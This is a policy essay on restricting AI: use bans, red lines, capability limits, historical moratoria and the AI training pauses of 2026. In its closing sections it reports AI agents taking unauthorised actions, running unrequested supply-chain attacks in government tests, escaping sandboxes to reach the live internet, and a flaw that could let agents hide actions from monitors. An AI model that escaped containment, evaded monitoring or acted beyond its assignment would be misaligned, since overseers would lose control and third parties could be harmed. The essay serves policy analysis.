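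- identifying people in public by their faces in real time for police work, with exceptions for cases such as missing people and terrorist threats

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Purely military systems are exempt.

Most of these bans restrict certain uses of an AI ability without restricting the ability itself. Using software to guess a worker's mood is illegal in an office, but a game may use the same software to respond to a player. This makes the rules easy for developers to accept, since they can keep their models and sell them for other purposes. But regulators then have to find forbidden uses inside thousands of workplaces.

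No regulator is known to have fined anyone so far under the EU's bans on certain AI uses. Fines became possible only in August 2025, and several countries were late in appointing the authorities that would issue them. An older case suggests what enforcement may look like. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company, €30.5 million under privacy law for building a database of billions of faces from the internet. Clearview replied that it had no customers in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable. A use ban is much easier to enforce against a company that has assets or customers in the country that passed it.

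Two further bans, on AI-generated intimate imagery and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, apply from 2 December 2026 (The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Months earlier, users of xAI's Grok chatbot had made it produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. The new bans have only just taken effect, so there is no enforcement record yet.

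Limits on generating nude images of real people will be a good test of how far a general model can be made to follow a narrow rule. A model that can draw a particular face and a naked body can probably combine them. A company can leave nude pictures out of the training data, teach the model to refuse, or check each request and image with a separate filter. But a user who downloads an image model can remove the filter, and the authorities would then have to find the user.

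### The call for red lines

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations. In it, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and to enforce the agreement. The organisers left the list to governments but suggested examples, including uses such as mass surveillance and control of nuclear weapons, and behaviours such as an AI copying itself without permission.

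The deadline is close, and governments have not made such an agreement. The closest they have come is the promises about nuclear weapons and the two-year mandate on autonomous weapons. The timetable was tight, but states have sometimes agreed on treaties that quickly. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who wants binding rules on autonomous weapons, told The Guardian that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months, about as long as the call gave them.

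The examples would have been hard to combine in one agreement. Governments do not want an AI to copy itself out of control, so they might accept a limit on this if somebody could define it and test for it. But several want mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An agreement on a few dangerous behaviours therefore looks more achievable than one that also covers uses some governments want. However, behaviours are harder to check than uses, since a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

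### An ability kept for a small group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the company's own levels of dangerous ability, the highest of which is "Critical". In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level. Only seven months earlier, it had treated a model as "High", one level down, for the first time.

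OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, claims lead over Claude Fable 5.1 in coding...* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber ability. So the company can sell the model to programmers and office workers while withholding its most dangerous ability from nearly all of them.

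This restrains access, which gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before ordinary criminals can use an equally capable tool, but it does not remove the ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra in simulations with the cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the assignment. A thief who stole the weights, or an employee who could switch off the filters, would have the same model.

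The restriction may not last long either. OpenAI says in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. In 2019 the company held back the full version of GPT-2, a much weaker language model, because it feared that people would use the model to generate fake news. Two recent graduates published a copy that August, and OpenAI released the original in November. Astra would be far more expensive to copy, but other leading companies train similar models themselves.

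Development also continued after a model reached the Critical level, apart from temporary pauses. OpenAI's rule calls for stronger safeguards at that level, so the company could keep the model and sell a restricted version. A government that wanted nobody to have such an ability would need a different rule.

### Whether an ability can be left out

The best evidence that a developer can leave out an ability comes from experiments with training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from training data, then trained several models from scratch on the rest. These models did badly on questions about the subject but about as well as models trained on unfiltered data on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of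 words) of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training.

Two important limits were that the models were small, with 6.9 billion weights, and that they could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it. A model that can search the web might therefore recover much of what its developer left out.

Removing knowledge after training has worked less well. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined a method meant to make a model forget hazardous material. Training the model on only ten unrelated examples recovered most of the ability, which showed that the method had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than erased it.

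Hacking is probably harder to separate from a model's useful abilities than dangerous biology is. A developer can delete papers about particular viruses from the training data, but a model learns to break into software largely by learning how software works and where programmers make mistakes. It needs the same skill to write safe code and repair flaws. The first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had built for programming. No published experiment has shown that a leading model can lose its ability to attack software and still be excellent at programming.

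Whether a narrow limit is practical depends on the kind of ability. Specialised knowledge that few customers need, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous, looks fairly separable from the rest of what a model learns, and a government could require companies to filter it out at modest cost. An ability that grows out of general skill at programming or planning does not look separable, so although companies can refuse to provide it to most users, preventing models from having it at all would probably require limiting their overall capability, and therefore their training. A narrow limit on such an ability would resemble the general halt that its supporters hoped to avoid.

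## Whether a pause with conditions for ending it works as designed

People may accept a limit on training more readily if they know what would end it. A conditional moratorium is a pause declared with exit criteria, the conditions for resuming work. Critics say that such pauses never end or that they collapse as soon as a rival sees an advantage, and both have happened.

### Gene splicing, 1974–76

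In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and have bacteria copy the result. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to give *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. Berg and his colleagues set no numerical test for ending it, but they called for an international meeting early the next year.

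About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with provisional rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued federal guidelines in June 1976.

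Most of the scientists who judged the criteria wanted to do the experiments. This was a conflict of interest, but it also gave them a reason to invent precautions quickly. No violation of the pause came to light. NIH began to relax the guidelines within three years, as experience suggested that the hazards were smaller than Berg's group had feared.

The timing helped too, because a pause that began in 1977 would have faced much stronger competition. Genentech, the first company built on the new technique, opened only two months before the guidelines appeared. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a loop of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet certified. The team said it had destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved loop.

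### Virus experiments, 2014–17 and again in 2025

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, news spread that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu able to pass through the air between ferrets. The following January, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on such research. It was planned to last 60 days but lasted a year.

The US government went further in October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu. It stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It also asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. Privately funded research could continue.

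The pause was to end when the government adopted a policy for reviewing these experiments. An advisory board made recommendations, and a consultancy wrote a risk assessment of about a thousand pages. Meanwhile NIH exempted 10 of the 21 projects it had halted. The health department published its review procedure in December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day.

Anyone could check whether this criterion had been met, because it required only that the government have a policy, but a policy does not necessarily make the research safe. The new panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that the procedure did not define clearly enough which experiments needed review.

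A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they did. The deadline passed in September, and the replacement still had not appeared at the end of 2025. Officials could therefore prolong this second pause by not finishing the new policy.

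### Nuclear tests, 1958–61

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to begin. He would renew the offer each year if the talks made progress on inspections. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviets tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

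The governments had not agreed on how to verify the moratorium, or on what counted as a test. While it lasted, scientists at Los Alamos set off nuclear reactions that released less energy than a pound of TNT, and judged them too small to matter. The moratorium had no criteria for ending it other than progress towards a treaty, which each government assessed for itself.

The American commitment expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower said the United States was free to test but would give notice first, and Nikita Khrushchev promised not to test unless the West did. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

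At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded a bomb on 1 September and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. A series that large takes months to prepare, and the Soviets had done so in secret. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test. Kennedy said in 1962 that his country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

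Still, the moratorium kept the three powers from testing for almost 34 months, much longer than the year Eisenhower first offered. It also gave negotiators time for the work that led to the partial test ban of 1963.

### Whaling since 1982

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member countries. In July 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to cut the limits for commercial whaling to zero from the 1985–86 season. Whalers had depleted one species after another, and scientists could not agree on how many whales were left. The moratorium covered healthy stocks as well as depleted ones but exempted hunting by indigenous peoples. The commission promised to assess the effects by 1990 and to consider setting other limits.

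Its scientists then produced the most precise exit criterion of any of these moratoria, a rule for turning estimates of a whale stock into a safe catch. In simplified form, whalers may take nothing while the stock is below 54% of its original size. Above that level,

annual catch = 3 × *μ* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P*

where *P* is the number of whales, *D* is that number as a fraction of the original stock, and *μ* measures how fast the stock can grow. If a stock of 50,000 whales stood at 70% of its original size and *μ* were 0.01, whalers could take 3 × 0.01 × 0.16 × 50,000 = 240 a year. The full procedure allows for uncertainty in all these values. The scientists tested it on simulated populations over 100 years, including cases where the data were badly wrong.

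In 1993 the chair of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because the commission would not act on this work. The commission accepted the formula in 1994 but refused to use it until members agreed on inspectors and observers, and talks on those collapsed in 2006. By then many members opposed killing whales for profit, regardless of how many whales there were. Changing the catch limits takes three-quarters of the votes, so just over a quarter can keep the moratorium in place. In 2018 members voted 41 to 27 against a Japanese plan to allow some commercial whaling.

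Some countries that wanted to keep whaling managed to do so despite the moratorium. Norway was exempt because it had formally objected, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan dropped its own objection under American pressure but kept catching whales under scientific research permits. It left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. Even so, commercial catches fell from more than ten thousand whales a year around 1980 to under a thousand in 2024, though shrinking demand for whale products also contributed.

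### What decided how they ended

| Moratorium | Exit criterion | Who judged it | If nobody acted | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Hazards better understood, or containment adequate | Scientists, then NIH | Pause continued, but with a meeting planned | Asked to join, and apparently did |
| Virus experiments, 2014 | A federal review policy | White House and health officials | Pause continued | Free to work without US federal money |
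| Nuclear tests | Progress towards a treaty | Each government | US promise expired | France never joined |
| Whaling | Assessment of stocks, later a formula | Three-quarters of the members voting | Zero catch continued | Free to object or leave |

Who applied the criterion for ending a pause mattered more than whether it was measurable. The gene-splicing criterion was vague, but that pause ended within a year because the judges wanted to resume and worked hard to satisfy themselves that the criterion had been met. Whaling had an exact formula, but the people voting no longer cared only about the number of whales. Judges can therefore use a measurable criterion to see when the original danger has passed and still decide to keep the pause.

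The defaults explain much of the remaining difference between the two moratoriums. Supporters of the whaling moratorium needed only to block a change, whereas supporters of the test moratorium had to keep persuading two rival governments to hold back. A pause that continues by default is safer if resuming too early would be disastrous. But it also gives people who dislike the technology for other reasons a permanent veto, which makes those who want it less willing to accept a pause.

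None of these moratoria bound every rival. This mattered least for gene splicing, where the researchers shared journals, meetings and often a funder, and most for nuclear tests, where a government that prepared in secret could gain an advantage over the others.

### Two open letters about AI

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has called for both a short pause and a conditional one. In an open letter in March 2023, it asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Laboratories were to use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

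The October 2025 statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Because it states conditions for lifting the ban, it is proposing a conditional moratorium, even if the ban lasts for decades. A signatory writing in Asia Times instead presents it as a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, so support came from more than one political side.

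The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether there is a consensus, which scientists count, or how many must agree. These details could determine whether the ban ever ended. If each of ten experts on a panel independently had an 80% chance of being satisfied by the evidence, all ten would be satisfied only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), but at least eight would be satisfied 68% of the time. Real experts influence each other, so the gap would probably be smaller, but the number required would still matter a great deal.

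Experts are far from agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at top AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Experts would also have to judge a system before anyone had built it. Whale scientists could test their formula on simulated whale populations because they understood how those populations grow, but nobody has a comparable model of how a superintelligence would behave.

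Pollsters can measure public support, but the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't say how much would be enough. A commenter on plex's forum post of the same name (2025) cites polling in which 64% thought that developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe, and only 5% supported the current fast, unregulated development. The poll shows support for waiting, but it doesn't show how the public would respond to a claim that the system was now safe. People who feared losing their jobs might still say no, as many members of the whaling commission did after the scientists had finished their formula.

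The second condition is still reasonable if the public should have a say in whether superintelligence exists. But a government that wanted the ban to end once the technical danger had passed would have to judge safety separately from public support.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into safety levels, each with its own safeguards against misuse and theft. If a model's abilities called for safeguards that were not yet in place, Anthropic committed to pausing training until they were. The company ran the tests and judged the results itself. The pause would continue by default, and no rival had to pause as well.

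Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The promise had depended only on Anthropic's own safeguards, and now it also depended on what its rivals were doing. Transformer titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The commitment seems to have lapsed under competition before anyone had used it.

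The argument for the change is that if a careful company stopped while less careful ones continued, one of the others might build the first dangerous model. But a company in a close race almost never has a significant lead, so the new wording excused Anthropic from pausing when keeping its original promise would have put it at a disadvantage. Outsiders also can't easily check how large a lead a company thinks it has.

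In the November essay on pacing, Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would persuade him of this.

### The training pauses of 2026

The title of Transformer's article soon looked premature. Both leading companies paused some of their training that summer and again in the autumn.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
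|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Its models' unauthorised actions during tests | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and outside cyber evaluations | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent got past limits on its internet access | Training, evaluation and use of tools by the most capable models | 11 days, by OpenAI's count |
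| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Initial training of the next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used its two-week summer pause to attack its own research systems in search of weaknesses and to extend its monitoring. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs had given more evidence that the model was aligned and the safeguards worked, but it didn't say how much evidence would be enough. The run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the post.

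The post also describes a much smaller conditional pause, in which stopping is the default. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. This rule is easier to apply than "more evidence of alignment" because, if doubt remains, the activity stops without any further decision. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

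Anthropic announced its own summer pause on 31 August. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety guardrails. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. In Nolan (2026), *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, asks for predictable pacing that others can verify instead of case-by-case decisions.

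OpenAI's September pause had the clearest exit criteria. According to its statement in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company would resume once it had confirmed that it had closed the gap in its network controls and had tested the system further by attacking it. These criteria were specific and OpenAI could meet them quickly, but they concerned the security of the environment around the model more than the model's behaviour. 北京商报 adds that OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned a new one with more work on alignment. Customers could use ChatGPT throughout the pause.

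The testing found real problems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and reached the live internet. The company fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. It counts the 11 days from 20 September, when it stopped the first run, and it had extended the pause to other work by 25 September.

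OpenAI did not tell the public it had resumed until 23 October, more than three weeks later. The day before, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company wrote the conditions for ending the pause, judged whether it had met them, and restarted before outsiders could object.

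OpenAI also held back a finished model, announcing on 28 September that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who runs its safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard (Báo Quảng Ninh's *OpenAI trì hoãn mô hình mới nhất*). It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised. The delay is better evidence of restraint than the training pauses, since OpenAI had already paid for the model and could have sold it. However, the delay restricts only the release, and OpenAI still has the model.

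Anthropic's latest delay is the only one of the four that didn't follow an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of training from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. In Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei says the company has used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The delay continues by default, as in 2023, but Anthropic alone will decide whether it is satisfied.

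The same announcement shows how much competition limits what a company will do alone. Anthropic will wait only 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends, though it may lengthen the wait later.

Six weeks is also a short delay given how fast development is moving. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. At that rate, a year with six weeks of complete standstill would still produce about 92 weeks of progress at last year's speed. The delay doesn't stop all research, so the actual loss would be smaller.

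### Whether such pauses last too long or not long enough

The companies' own pauses do not support the fear that a pause will become permanent. They lasted days or weeks, and the people who judged them had products to sell. Anthropic's IPO filing warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The filing also disclosed a pause of more than a month to protect model weights from theft, which may be the delay that Amodei later described. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of his essay, which suggests that investors did not mind, though the price may have moved for other reasons.

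These pauses weaken the claim that no company will ever stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI says that it paused in September at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit). But short pauses after embarrassing incidents set a company back much less than a halt of several years would. A company that can't show its agents are contained also risks lawsuits and new regulation if it carries on, so the pause was partly in OpenAI's own interest.

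For a longer pause, rivals would have to stop together. Siddiqui (2026), who thought agreement might be difficult, reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with other laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Suppose five companies agreed to pause, and the pause ended as soon as one resumed. If each had a 1% chance of resuming in any month, the pause would have a 55% chance of lasting a year (0.99⁶⁰). At 10% a month, the chance would be about 0.2%. So a voluntary pause among several companies needs either every company to be very reliable or a government that can enforce it.

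Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, thinks governments would do no better, because a conditional pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating. The test moratorium partly supports him, since it had no inspections and ended with a surprise. But it lasted nearly three years despite suspicion, including 20 months after the American promise had expired. Amir also says that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that Anthropic replied that rival models already had the same vulnerability. That episode shows that stopping one company is futile when its competitors share the danger, but it doesn't show that stopping all of them would be futile.

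The latest proposals would set conditions in advance. OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on successive capability thresholds and to show that they have enough safeguards before passing each one. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20, and a better model would score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

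Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It therefore includes part of a condition for ending a pause, but not who would judge whether that condition had been met or how rivals would be bound, which mattered more in the earlier moratoria. Amodei's plan handles both better, at least within one country. He wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and the government can block those that exceed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

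A moratorium imposed by law or treaty would run a greater risk of lasting too long, because officials seldom lose anything by keeping a ban. The 2025 virus order shows how easily this can happen without anyone intending it. One remedy is to keep the pause as the default but require an independent body to publish a judgement on each criterion by a fixed date. Governments that ignored a judgement would then at least have to explain why. This would not have ended the whaling moratorium, but it would have shown much earlier that many members objected to whaling for reasons other than the number of whales.

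Whaling also shows that both complaints can be true of the same moratorium. The whaling moratorium became permanent for countries that had little wish to hunt, while those that most wanted to hunt objected or left. The whales still did well, because killing a few hundred a year does much less harm than killing ten thousand. A moratorium on superintelligence that stopped everyone except the two or three most determined developers would have failed, if its supporters are right about the danger.
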